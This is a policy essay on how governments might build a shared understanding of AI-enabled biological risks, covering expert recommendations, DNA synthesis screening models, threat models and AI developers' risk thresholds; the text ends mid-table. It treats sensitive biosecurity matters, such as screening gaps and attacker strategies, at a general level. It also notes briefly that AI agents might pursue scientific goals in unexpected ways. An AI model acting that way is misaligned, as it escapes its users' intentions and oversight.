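# Building a shared international understanding of AI-enabled biological risks

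## What governments are being asked to understand together

AI-enabled biological risk, sometimes written "AIxBio", is the chance that AI systems help to cause biological harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident. The harm can affect people, animals or crops, and outbreaks can cross borders, so each government has reason to care about laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI developers governed by other countries' laws. For now, governments assess the danger separately, using different evidence and definitions. Since 2024, two overlapping groups of experts have pressed for a shared understanding. One group meets in a dialogue that INHR, a US-registered organisation with an arm in Geneva, runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The other works through the AIxBio Global Forum, set up by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation.

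### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose AI model learns from a very large and broad body of data and can do many kinds of task. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which are programs that work through a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. In biology, people can use these models to explain a paper, compare methods or work out why an experiment failed.

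A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as genome sequences, protein structures or records of epidemics, and does tasks in the life sciences. A researcher might use one to predict the shape a protein will fold into, or to propose a protein that does not exist in nature. Scientists have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on both problems, as the US National Academies note in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A model's output is typically a sequence of letters or a set of coordinates, which means little to someone without training.

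The first kind of model mostly supplies knowledge and advice, and the second supplies designs. This division is becoming less clear because an agent can now operate specialist software for its user, who might then not need to learn it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the two technologies together may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. The Forum's members build one of those two technologies.

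### From a design to a harm

A design on a computer can cause harm only if someone turns it into physical material, finds out whether it works as the model predicted, produces it in quantity and releases it. A project can fail at any of these steps. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* that a sequence's value and hazards are both predictions until someone synthesises and tests it. The National Academies found that laboratory testing is still necessary to learn whether a designed molecule works. Their committee also judged, according to the National Academies' announcement, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, that physical production remained a significant barrier and that too little data existed to train models to design new viruses with specified dangerous traits. The committee made that judgement in 2025, and the tools have improved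 since.

One of the main controls is synthesis screening, which applies when a design is about to be made into physical material. Most laboratories buy DNA and RNA from companies that make it to order, and screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, before anything ships. But the Congressional Research Service cites a worry at NIST, the US standards institute, that AI could produce new sequences of concern that current screening tools would miss.

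"Uplift" is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. In a project overview, NTI (2026) distinguishes uplift from the capability of the model itself and from the strength of the controls around it, and adds that no evaluation of any of these directly measures biological risk. A model may score well on biology questions and still give a novice little practical help. Even a large uplift leads to harm only if someone misuses it or causes an accident with it.

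In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press notice for an assessment by international experts. This uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as much as the models' capabilities.

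Biosafety means measures against accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. For example, a sealed cabinet keeps a researcher from breathing in a virus. Biosecurity means measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release of agents, data, equipment and skills, for example locking the freezer and recording who holds the key.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, already bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspection body, and the Pacific Forum, a policy institute, points out that it lacks provisions for verification and that past violators went unpunished. The member states' working group on strengthening the treaty met in Geneva in December 2025 (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

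### The INHR recommendations

The INHR/CNAS dialogue presented its proposal at that December meeting. The dialogue focuses mainly on the safety of military AI. Its participants include retired generals, diplomats, specialists and people from the private sector. They come from thirteen countries, including China, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025 the group consulted experts at the AI for Good summit and the BWC in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

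INHR launched the resulting *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) on 12 December at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva. The invitation, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025), named Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar of the United Service Institution of India as speakers.

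The list of endorsers depends on the edition. The one dated December 2025 has fourteen organisations, INHR itself included. A second, undated edition from INHR has fifteen: it adds Pour Demain, of Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, of Hong Kong, and leaves out St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser. Neither edition explains the change, and anyone who wants to cite Russian institutional support should check which text is in hand. Both lists contain

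- four organisations with a Chinese base: Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Johns Hopkins center, Sentinel Bio and the Council on Strategic Risks from the United States;
- the United Service Institution from India;
- European bodies such as Alethia in Poland and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Switzerland.

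No government endorsed the document. Members of the working group took part as individuals, and the text does not necessarily reflect all their views. CNAS experts helped draft it, though CNAS's policy is not to endorse such documents. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, paid for the dialogue.

The preamble states that governments, research laboratories and industry would benefit from a better shared understanding of the risks, and from more awareness of best practices and effective measures against them. It cites no survey or incident in support, so the claim should be given only the weight of considered opinion from people who work on the problem in several countries.

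The recommendations apply to highly capable general-purpose and biological models. They cover only high-consequence outcomes, meaning widespread harm to people, animals or plants that could have a global impact, but they set no minimum number of deaths or size of loss. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recounts a fictional scenario that NTI wrote for an exercise at the Munich Security Conference. The scenario gives a sense of the scale experts have in mind, though its figures are not forecasts. In it, an extremist group uses AI tools to engineer a virus, and the resulting pandemic causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

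The drafters limit the scope because they accept that identifying every type of risk is hard. They ask governments to begin with tests for the capabilities that could lead to the worst harms. A narrow scope probably also makes agreement easier, since few governments would gain from a global pandemic, whatever they think about AI regulation in general.

The twenty measures fall into four groups.

| Group | Measures | What the drafters ask of governments |
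|---|---|---|
| Awareness, training and capacity | 3 | Train specialists in government, companies and universities; work with developers on risk assessment and testing; encourage investors to tie start-up funding to safety training |
| Evaluations, testing and industry practice | 8 | Set standards for tests before release; build the capacity to probe models inside government; study the risks of open release; consider mandates where competition defeats voluntary practice |
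| National governance | 5 | Write a national policy framework; name an agency to link the security, health and AI authorities; evaluate levels of risk; set policies for synthesis screening |
| International cooperation | 4 | Consider a source of scientific advice for BWC members; explore agreements or institutions; name a contact point for other governments; share information about threats |

The recommendations vary in firmness. Governments should "require" regular safety evaluations for the capabilities of most concern, but should only consider the circumstances in which it might be appropriate to regulate open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The recommendations also call for evaluators to look at models, robots and software tools as one connected system, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's concern about combinations.

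One proposed measure is for governments to build teams that probe AI models for dangerous capabilities. Where confirming a danger in the laboratory could itself create a dangerous biological construct, the teams should use safe substitute experiments instead. This rules out the most direct proof that a model can help make such a construct, so any shared understanding of the risk will rest on indirect evidence.

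Sixteen of the twenty measures are mainly domestic. Even the evaluation of risk levels comes under national governance. Each government is to consult AI developers, biosecurity experts, intelligence agencies and health officials, but is not instructed to compare its conclusions with anyone else's. The four international measures would open channels through which governments could do so, but none includes a joint assessment, meaning a written judgement of the risk by experts from several countries. The document gives a reason for building a shared understanding but doesn't set out a method.

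The drafters acknowledge at the start of their glossary that many of the terms have no globally agreed definition, which is an obstacle to shared understanding. They take their definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from World Health Organization guidance and extend both to cover AI. In the glossary, biosafety also includes protection against a model's false or unintended outputs, and biosecurity includes protection against the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that allow whoever holds them to run the model. A health ministry that uses the older, narrower meanings could agree to "stronger biosecurity" without considering the security of an AI company's servers.

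### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI had reached a similar conclusion earlier. A report by its biosecurity staff recommended an international "AI-Bio Forum". In June 2024 a group within the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on disease threats, backed the idea in the Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The Forum had already met online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers taking part, according to NTI. They included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and representatives of multilateral institutions. The participants noted that no global platform existed for sharing best practice on the subject.

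One participant argued for including countries that have no advanced AI of their own, because the benefits take investment but "the risks will come for free". NTI built on the remark in a white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, which described work on safeguards as fragmented and confined to a handful of companies and organisations, mostly in the West, although the consequences of misuse would almost certainly cross borders. NTI staff compared seven existing bodies to help design the Forum. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member states, appealed most as a model of credibility, but it takes about two years to produce a standard. The staff thought a new UN body for AI was unlikely and chose to start the Forum as an independent, non-governmental one, aiming to separate it from NTI within two to three years.

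The Forum has three aims, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page:

1. to develop a shared understanding of the biosecurity risks associated with AI;
2. to support tools and practices that guard against those risks and protect beneficial uses;
3. to promote national and global governance.

It has more than 25 members, 19 of whom have chosen to be named. They include people from Google DeepMind, the research institute RAND and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and from institutions in China, India, Jordan and Singapore. Working groups, including one on how to evaluate models, do the technical work. NTI also publishes regular scans of new capabilities.

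The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), issued in July, is the Forum's main public text so far. The signatories raise three concerns. AI could make it easier to cause harm, by giving malicious people knowledge and help with troubleshooting. It could increase the worst possible harm, through pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature. And it could weaken defences, such as disease surveillance, medical treatments and synthesis screening. Roughly, the first concern is about general-purpose models and the second is about biological ones. The signatories add that AI agents might increase the danger even when the user means no harm, by pursuing a scientific goal in unexpected ways.

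Current models can design single molecules such as toxins and proteins, and the signatories say future models could make it possible to design whole viral or bacterial genomes. They call the timeline uncertain, but say that misusing AI to design worse pathogens could be feasible "within the next few years" without sufficient safeguards. They also concede that building an engineered virus from an AI design is "not trivial". The National Academies would probably agree with that last point, but their committee described the barrier as it stood, while the signatories stress that it keeps falling.

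NTI referred to "more than 35" experts in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. The dated copy of the statement has 40 names, and a later copy on the AIxBio Global Forum website has 43. The signatories, who signed as individuals, include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The list is good evidence that serious people in China, the United States, Nigeria, India and elsewhere accept the same description of the danger. It doesn't help much in judging how likely the danger is, because the statement contains no probabilities and people who doubted it had no reason to sign.

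The Forum and the INHR dialogue are not independent sources of evidence either. Tianjin University's centre, Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio and the United Service Institution of India all endorsed the INHR recommendations, and each has someone among the Forum's named members. Two of those members, Zhang and Panwar, spoke at the INHR launch. The overlap is useful because the same people can take a draft from one group to the other, but both groups are made up of experts who advise governments and cannot commit them. NTI's own *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* found a need for an official international forum to assess and address these risks.

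## Whether countries need a common picture of the risk

The INHR recommendations and the AIxBio Global Forum mostly assume that a shared understanding of the risk would help. That assumption needs an argument, because a government can test AI models, screen DNA orders and prepare for outbreaks whatever other governments believe, and some analysts think international talks on the subject would achieve little or do harm.

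Governments have a common picture of the risk when they roughly agree on who might use AI to cause biological harm, how they might do it and how likely it is, and when each knows that the others agree. A joint assessment is one way to reach a common picture. Governments can have one without a treaty, which would bind them to act on it. This distinction matters because several objections to international work on this subject are objections to a treaty rather than to a common picture.

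### A gap in one country

Even if American suppliers screen their orders, a customer can still buy DNA elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay, says that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China and warns that a single lax supplier can create a loophole that defeats everyone's controls. Competition helps keep such loopholes open. Gammack, a supplier whose own company screens orders, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider that skips the checks may win the order.

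In a hypothetical case, ten countries supply synthetic DNA. Suppliers in nine of them stop 95% of dangerous orders, and suppliers in the tenth stop none. A buyer who places a dangerous order in a random country has an 85.5% chance of being stopped (0.9 × 0.95), but one who knows about the tenth country always gets through. If suppliers in all ten countries instead stopped 80% of dangerous orders, both buyers would have an 80% chance of being stopped.

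| Screening | Chance of stopping one order, random buyer | Chance of stopping one order, informed buyer | Chance that at least one of three orders succeeds, random buyer | Chance that at least one of three orders succeeds, informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine countries stop 95%, one stops none | 85.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 100% |
| All ten countries stop 80% | 80% | 80% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The even system stops fewer orders from buyers who choose blindly, but knowing the market doesn't help a buyer get past it. It stops more orders overall once about 6% of dangerous buyers know where the gap is. Equal standards also need to be high. When every country stops 80% of dangerous orders, a buyer who makes three independent attempts succeeds at least once almost half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%). If all ten countries stopped 95%, that figure would fall to about 14%.

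The example assumes that a random buyer is equally likely to try each country and picks afresh each time, that every dangerous order is equally hard to spot, and that attempts are independent. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If all ten countries ran identical software, they would all make the same decision about a given order, and the chance that at least one of three attempts with the same sequence succeeded would be 20%. The example also leaves out the police, so a refused buyer simply tries again. It ignores machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench. It counts a delivered parcel as a success for the attacker, although later steps towards causing harm can still fail.

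Some of the strongest supporters of screening reject the weakest-link argument. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the US think tank Institute for Progress, compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. Besides blocking orders, screening could likewise deter malicious buyers and leave records for investigators.

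The paper reports a model, made with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which a bad actor may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get caught, or try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference. Results improved quickly above 50–60%, and the paper sets a target of more than 80%, provided buyers can't easily identify the suppliers that don't screen. About 70% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the European Union, so rules in those three places would achieve most of the target. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, repeated these goals for 2030. They write for Sentinel Bio, which contributed to the original plan, so their agreement adds no independent support.

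The model works only if the buyer doesn't know which countries screen. In the ten-country example, 90% of countries screen, which is above the target, but a buyer who knows the one that doesn't will always succeed. The comparison with cars also favors the model a little, because a thief chooses among thousands of cars in a hurry, while a patient attacker chooses among roughly 200 companies. Still, the paper weakens the claim that every country must take part before anyone is safer.

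Governments also need to measure screening in the same way. According to ChinaTalk, firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. The Institute for Progress counts companies instead, and finds that too few screen. An official who looked only at capacity could conclude that screening was nearly complete.

### From common protection to a common picture

None of this proves that governments must believe the same things, since they could all screen DNA for different reasons. But shared beliefs can affect whether governments think screening is worth the cost and whether they trust others to do it. *Weakest-link control of invasive species* (2018), a study of biosecurity on farms and in forests, treats the problem as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and anyone who doubts the others does better to hunt a hare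 alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does. Everyone is better off in the first, but not investing is safer for anyone who is unsure what the neighbours will do.

Suppose screening costs a country 2 units and brings it a benefit of 3, but only if every other country screens too. Screening is then worthwhile only if the government sees more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will screen. If nine others decide independently, it must be about 96% confident in each. With two others, about 82% is enough. Seeing its neighbours reach the same judgement of the danger gives a government some reason for that confidence, and seeing them pass laws requiring screening would give it a better one. Payments could also change the decision, and the farm study examines how large a payment would get people to invest when they otherwise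 would not. If partial coverage is worth having, as the Institute for Progress believes, a government can be less certain that every other country will screen than this example requires.

Trade could spread some safeguards without countries agreeing on the risk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market-access rules may spread screening through economic incentives rather than multilateral diplomacy. In a similar case, the Institute for Progress spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. The supplier didn't need a view on AI to do this. But such incentives don't reach firms with no interest in American customers or money. Someone also has to decide which sequences count as dangerous as AI designs move away from known ones. Hopkins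 herself recommends aligning the rules with international standards, which countries can't write without some agreement about the danger.

### Lewis's conditions for agreement

A second argument for a common picture comes from a critic of international agreements on AI and biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), sets three conditions for an agreement on AI:

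1. the parties share a perception of the risk and threat;
2. they all agree that the risk needs to be addressed;
3. they accept limits on who takes part.

Lewis takes the first condition from the Cold War. He writes that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to a generation of arms agreements because Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and feared another one with nuclear weapons. He sees nothing comparable today. China and Russia appear unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and China seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also wants the leaders of the major nuclear powers to be personally committed. He concludes that an agreement on AI and biological weapons is out of reach for now.

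One of Lewis's first two conditions can hold without the other. China could share the United States' estimate of the danger exactly and still prefer to deal with it alone. So on his account, a common picture of the risk would be necessary for an agreement but far from sufficient.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) start from a similar premise but draw the opposite lesson. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, they wanted the US and Chinese governments to begin with a common understanding of AI's possible harms and leave specific outcomes for later. That order makes sense if a shared perception has to come first. But in Lewis's history, leaders came to share a perception through a war and a near-disaster, and nothing in it suggests that a committee's report can frighten a head of government. It seems reasonable to hope, more modestly, that if something does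 frighten leaders later, earlier joint work would make them more likely to fear the same thing.

It is hard to say how far countries already share a picture of the risk. Analysts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* called AI-designed bioweapons a concern of both Xi and Trump. But in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of CEPA fellows' views, Kevin Allison said that the two sides define "risk" differently and that Beijing cares above all about protecting the Party. His colleague Emily Otto accepted the difference but saw common ground in the fear of losing control of AI. Reluctance to cooperate also extends beyond Beijing and Moscow. *Biosecurity 2026* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026), a summary of a workshop at an American national laboratory, reports that US policymakers no longer think they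 have much to gain and little to lose from cooperation on biosecurity.

### Misreading a rival

Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, worries about what governments might do without a common picture of the risk. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, from September 2026, he first argues that because the same tools serve medicine and weapons, their use reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. He adds that a state's interest in biological weapons comes from its long-term strategy and its view of its rivals, rather than from laboratory work.

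Paxton then cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on objective facts. They tend to assume the worst, and suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. Prominent Americans say that the United States must keep its lead in AI and shut China out of the gains. Some of them also say that AI has a 10–25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both claims could see a threat despite any reassurance, and could revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons as well. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which responds in kind, and both end up arming.

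Material for such fears is easy to find. In *Pathogen as Policy*, a memo from the Hudson Institute in Washington, Sobolik (2025) warns that a China dominant in biotechnology could engineer a virus that attacks certain ethnic groups and spares its own people. Lewis notes that China has voiced concern about the weaponisation of AI. He also mentions a case in which a government acted on a misreading. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Lewis calls the suspected weapons biological, but the suspicion concerned chemical ones. He uses the case to show how hard verification is, though it supports Paxton's argument at least as well.

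Paxton says only that China "may" read American policy this way, and he offers no evidence that China has changed its estimate. His argument is also difficult to use in support of a joint assessment. If experts from both countries agreed that AI was making biological weapons easier to build, each government would have better reason to fear the other, because agreement about what the technology can do does not settle what a rival means to do with it. To settle that, governments would have to show each other some of their defensive research and the rules that govern it. An assessment confined to terrorists and accidents would be much easier to write, because both countries are potential victims, but it would leave most of Paxton's problem unsolved.

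### The objections

Lewis also thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and just as likely to infect the attacker. He accepts that AI helps with the design, but thinks it changes neither the practical difficulties of an attack nor the reasons against one. States have built stockpiles, yet he can name only two uses, on a salad bar and in the subway. He overlooks the anthrax letters of 2001, though a longer list of small attacks would still fit his view. Paxton, who wants more cooperation, agrees that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons.

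This reasoning applies best to an army, which wants to hit its enemy and spare its own side. It applies less well to a group that doesn't care who falls ill, and not at all to accidents. Experts also disagree about how much AI changes the earlier steps. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports on an open letter in which technology executives and scientists wrote that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that any AI-designed virus still requires the work of a trained technician. If Lewis is right, a treaty would use scarce political effort on a small danger. A joint assessment is a way to find out, and governments that ended up agreeing with him would also have a common picture of the risk.

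Lewis makes a stronger case for keeping the group small. Each additional participant makes agreement harder, and he considers the United Nations too diffuse a place to start. He would also keep company executives from sitting as equals with states, since their presence could turn negotiations into seminars. The stag-hunt model supports a small group, because a government needs less confidence in each partner when it has fewer of them. But a small group leaves out the countries where the next gap may appear.

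A joint assessment should work roughly like a seminar, since its writers don't have to bind anyone and can record disagreements that negotiators would have to resolve. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes a trial of such a body in which rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina and a science adviser from the United States worked with other experts on AI and biosecurity. The participants informally endorsed a common report but did not attempt recommendations. Because the trial was a simulation, it shows that such people can write together but not whether their governments would listen. Assessments can also be weakened if the writers cut every finding that somebody dislikes.

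Governments may also negotiate in bad faith, and a treaty that limited AI models would be vulnerable to this. Lewis warns that China may negotiate to hamper American progress, and recalls that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered US weapons but not its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects AI regulations, especially those China proposes, to put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage.

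Countries can review evidence together without either giving up an AI model. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, in which a country loses out if its rival secretly cheats, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each country takes steps it wants to take anyway and shows the other that it has done so. Arms control is contingent, while a joint assessment is much closer to demonstrated cooperation. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is similar, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes it as a confidence-building measure that restrains neither country's AI.

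Some of the worry remains because test results reveal what a country's models can do, and a list of dangerous capabilities can later become a list of limits. Chinese developers release more of their models openly, so a finding that open release is the main danger would burden them, while a finding against the most capable closed models would burden American companies. Both governments would therefore have a motive to influence the findings.

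Another objection is that publicity could spread information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Warnings that AI puts biological weapons within reach may interest people who had never considered them, and a careful account of weak controls could help those people find the gaps. In the ten-country example, publishing the name of the country that doesn't screen would cut the chance of stopping a previously ignorant buyer from 85.5% to zero. The Institute for Progress opposes even public lists of suppliers that do screen, because attackers could use them to see which suppliers to avoid.

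A joint assessment is more likely than a treaty to expose weaknesses, because it has to describe the danger to be useful, while a treaty can require its members to close gaps without saying where they are. The best reply is that governments can share an assessment without publishing it, and that the general warning is already public, with heads of the leading AI companies among its signatories. Restricting the details should remove much of the hazard, but it also means fewer people can spot a mistake.

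A shared assessment could also lead every country to make the same mistake. Suppose three governments study a danger separately, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they instead rely on one joint assessment with a 10% chance of missing it, all three will miss it 10% of the time, even though the joint assessment is twice as good as each separate one. Using identical screening software in every country has the same weakness. Separate assessments aren't fully independent, since officials read the same few studies and consult overlapping groups of experts, as the membership of the INHR and NTI groups shows, but a joint process could remove the independence they do have.

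The remedy is to keep producing national assessments, compare them with their evidence and dissents visible, and set a date for revising them. That gives governments a common set of questions and a record of where their answers differ, which is less than some advocates want. An error would last longer in a treaty, because governments would have to renegotiate it, whereas experts can correct an assessment in its next edition. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* observes that states drafted the existing agreements for government programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities, and that these agreements fit poorly now that capabilities are spread across universities, start-ups and contract laboratories.

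## Agreeing which risks to assess and where the thresholds lie

Experts can compare national assessments only if those assessments answer the same question. "How dangerous is AI in biology?" is too vague. One expert may picture a student copying a known pathogen and another a careless start-up, and both could write "high risk" while rating different risks. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find that AI developers and policymakers have not set clear and consistent boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risk. Anyone who organises a joint assessment has to set such boundaries before the experts start on the evidence.

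### Writing a threat model

A threat model names who might cause harm, in what setting, by what route, and which obstacle AI would remove. For a joint assessment it should also say how bad the harm would be. A deliberately general example might read:

- Actor: a small group with basic university training in biology, which wants to cause mass harm.
- Setting: a rented laboratory in a country that rarely inspects such places.
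- Route: the group makes a known agent and releases it.
- Obstacle: the members have nobody to ask when their work fails, and an AI model would answer them.
- Severity: an outbreak that spreads to several countries and kills more than 10,000 people.

Whether AI adds to a threat depends on what is stopping a group from carrying it out. If the group could get advice but not DNA, a better chatbot would change little, and the experts should study DNA suppliers instead. The description of the threat should also specify a time period, such as the next two years, because people who disagree about the danger often have different dates in mind.

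The result of a risk assessment depends a good deal on which actor it considers. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone person gains mostly information and help with troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills to act on the same information. Insiders can get round the checks on users, so controls on the model do less to stop them. States may gain relatively little because they are already highly capable, but even a modest gain could matter in a programme with specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

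OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has five criteria that could be used to check a draft list of risks. There must be a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm in the threat model must be severe, and it must be harm that people could not already cause in that way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement criterion needs care, because a list limited to risks that experts can safely test may leave out some of the worst. OpenAI keeps a second list of risks that need more research, and a joint assessment could do the same.

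### Novices or experts

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that AI could help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats and help highly skilled people make weapons. Novices are the more urgent concern in one sense, since far more people have a basic scientific education than years of specialist experience, and developers already treat their leading models as able to help them. Experts can also reason from the history of known agents. But a skilled team might make an agent worse than any known one, and existing vaccines and tests might fail against it. OpenAI's framework associates help for novices with more frequent attacks, and new agents with possibly millions of deaths.

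A smaller uplift can deserve more attention if the attacks it enables are deadlier. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a successful attack in a given year, and AI triples it. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.03 a year. Suppose also that ten expert teams each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and AI raises it by 50%. Their expected number rises from 0.01 to 0.015. If a novice attack kills 1,000 people and an expert attack kills a million, AI adds 20 expected deaths a year through the novices and 5,000 through the experts.

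These numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If an expert attack killed 4,000 people instead of a million, the two dangers would be equal. Still, the example shows why a joint assessment should use a separate threat model for each danger and report two results. A single rating of "moderate uplift" would hide the difference that matters most to a health ministry deciding what to prepare for.

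### Misuse only, or accidents too

Most assessments of AI and biology have focused on deliberate misuse. GovAI's August 2026 report *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that accidents need more attention. It points out that accidents have long happened in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI allows more people to attempt more ambitious work, so accidents could become more common even if each experiment stayed as safe as before. The report also describes "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who handle dangerous materials at the edge of the normal rules. Their intentions are benign or ambiguous, so a threat model that starts with terrorists will miss them.

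Sudarshan and Hersman accept that laboratory accidents are usually less serious than deliberate attacks, though more frequent. This is the main argument for leaving most accidents out of an international assessment, which would otherwise fill up with spills that other governments don't need to know about. Studying accidents also requires different evidence from studying misuse. Experts can study misuse by testing what a model will help someone do, but to study accidents they need records of what happens in laboratories, which may not want to share them.

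The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests that accidents, too, are a politically difficult subject. A sensible compromise is to include only accidents that could start a cross-border outbreak, and to give them their own threat model. In that model, the actor might be an inexperienced laboratory, and the obstacle that AI removes might be the difficulty that once kept such a laboratory from attempting the work.

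### Which AI systems to include

General-purpose models are the convenient place to start because a small number of companies make the most capable ones, and several publish thresholds and test results. Biological AI models are much more scattered, and an assessment limited to general-purpose models would miss them. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and it found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

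There is also a good argument for assessing the systems together. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), traces the wider spread of dangerous capabilities to the combination of AI advice, AI-enabled design, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. Some of these technologies already work together. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot, directed by scripts that an OpenAI model wrote, assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

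The drawback is that there are too many combinations to test. Ten general-purpose models, 50 biological tools and five kinds of laboratory robot make 2,500 possible systems, so the experts will have to choose a few and explain why. They should also specify how far towards a physical hazard each system gets. Chan and colleagues distinguish between predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, constructing a viable organism and constructing a dangerous one. These distinctions matter because a newspaper could describe any of the five as "AI designs life", although only the last is the harm that governments fear.

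### How the developers' thresholds differ

A risk threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or government says stronger measures are needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as an "if-then" commitment: if a model can do a certain thing, then the company should add certain protections. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapon and another for novel ones, which the company's reports on its models call CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. It uses the same wording for tiers 2 and 3 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

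| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model helps to do | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve current filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; identify the most worrying routes and inform policymakers |
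| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Put strong safeguards in place before release, and strong security during development |
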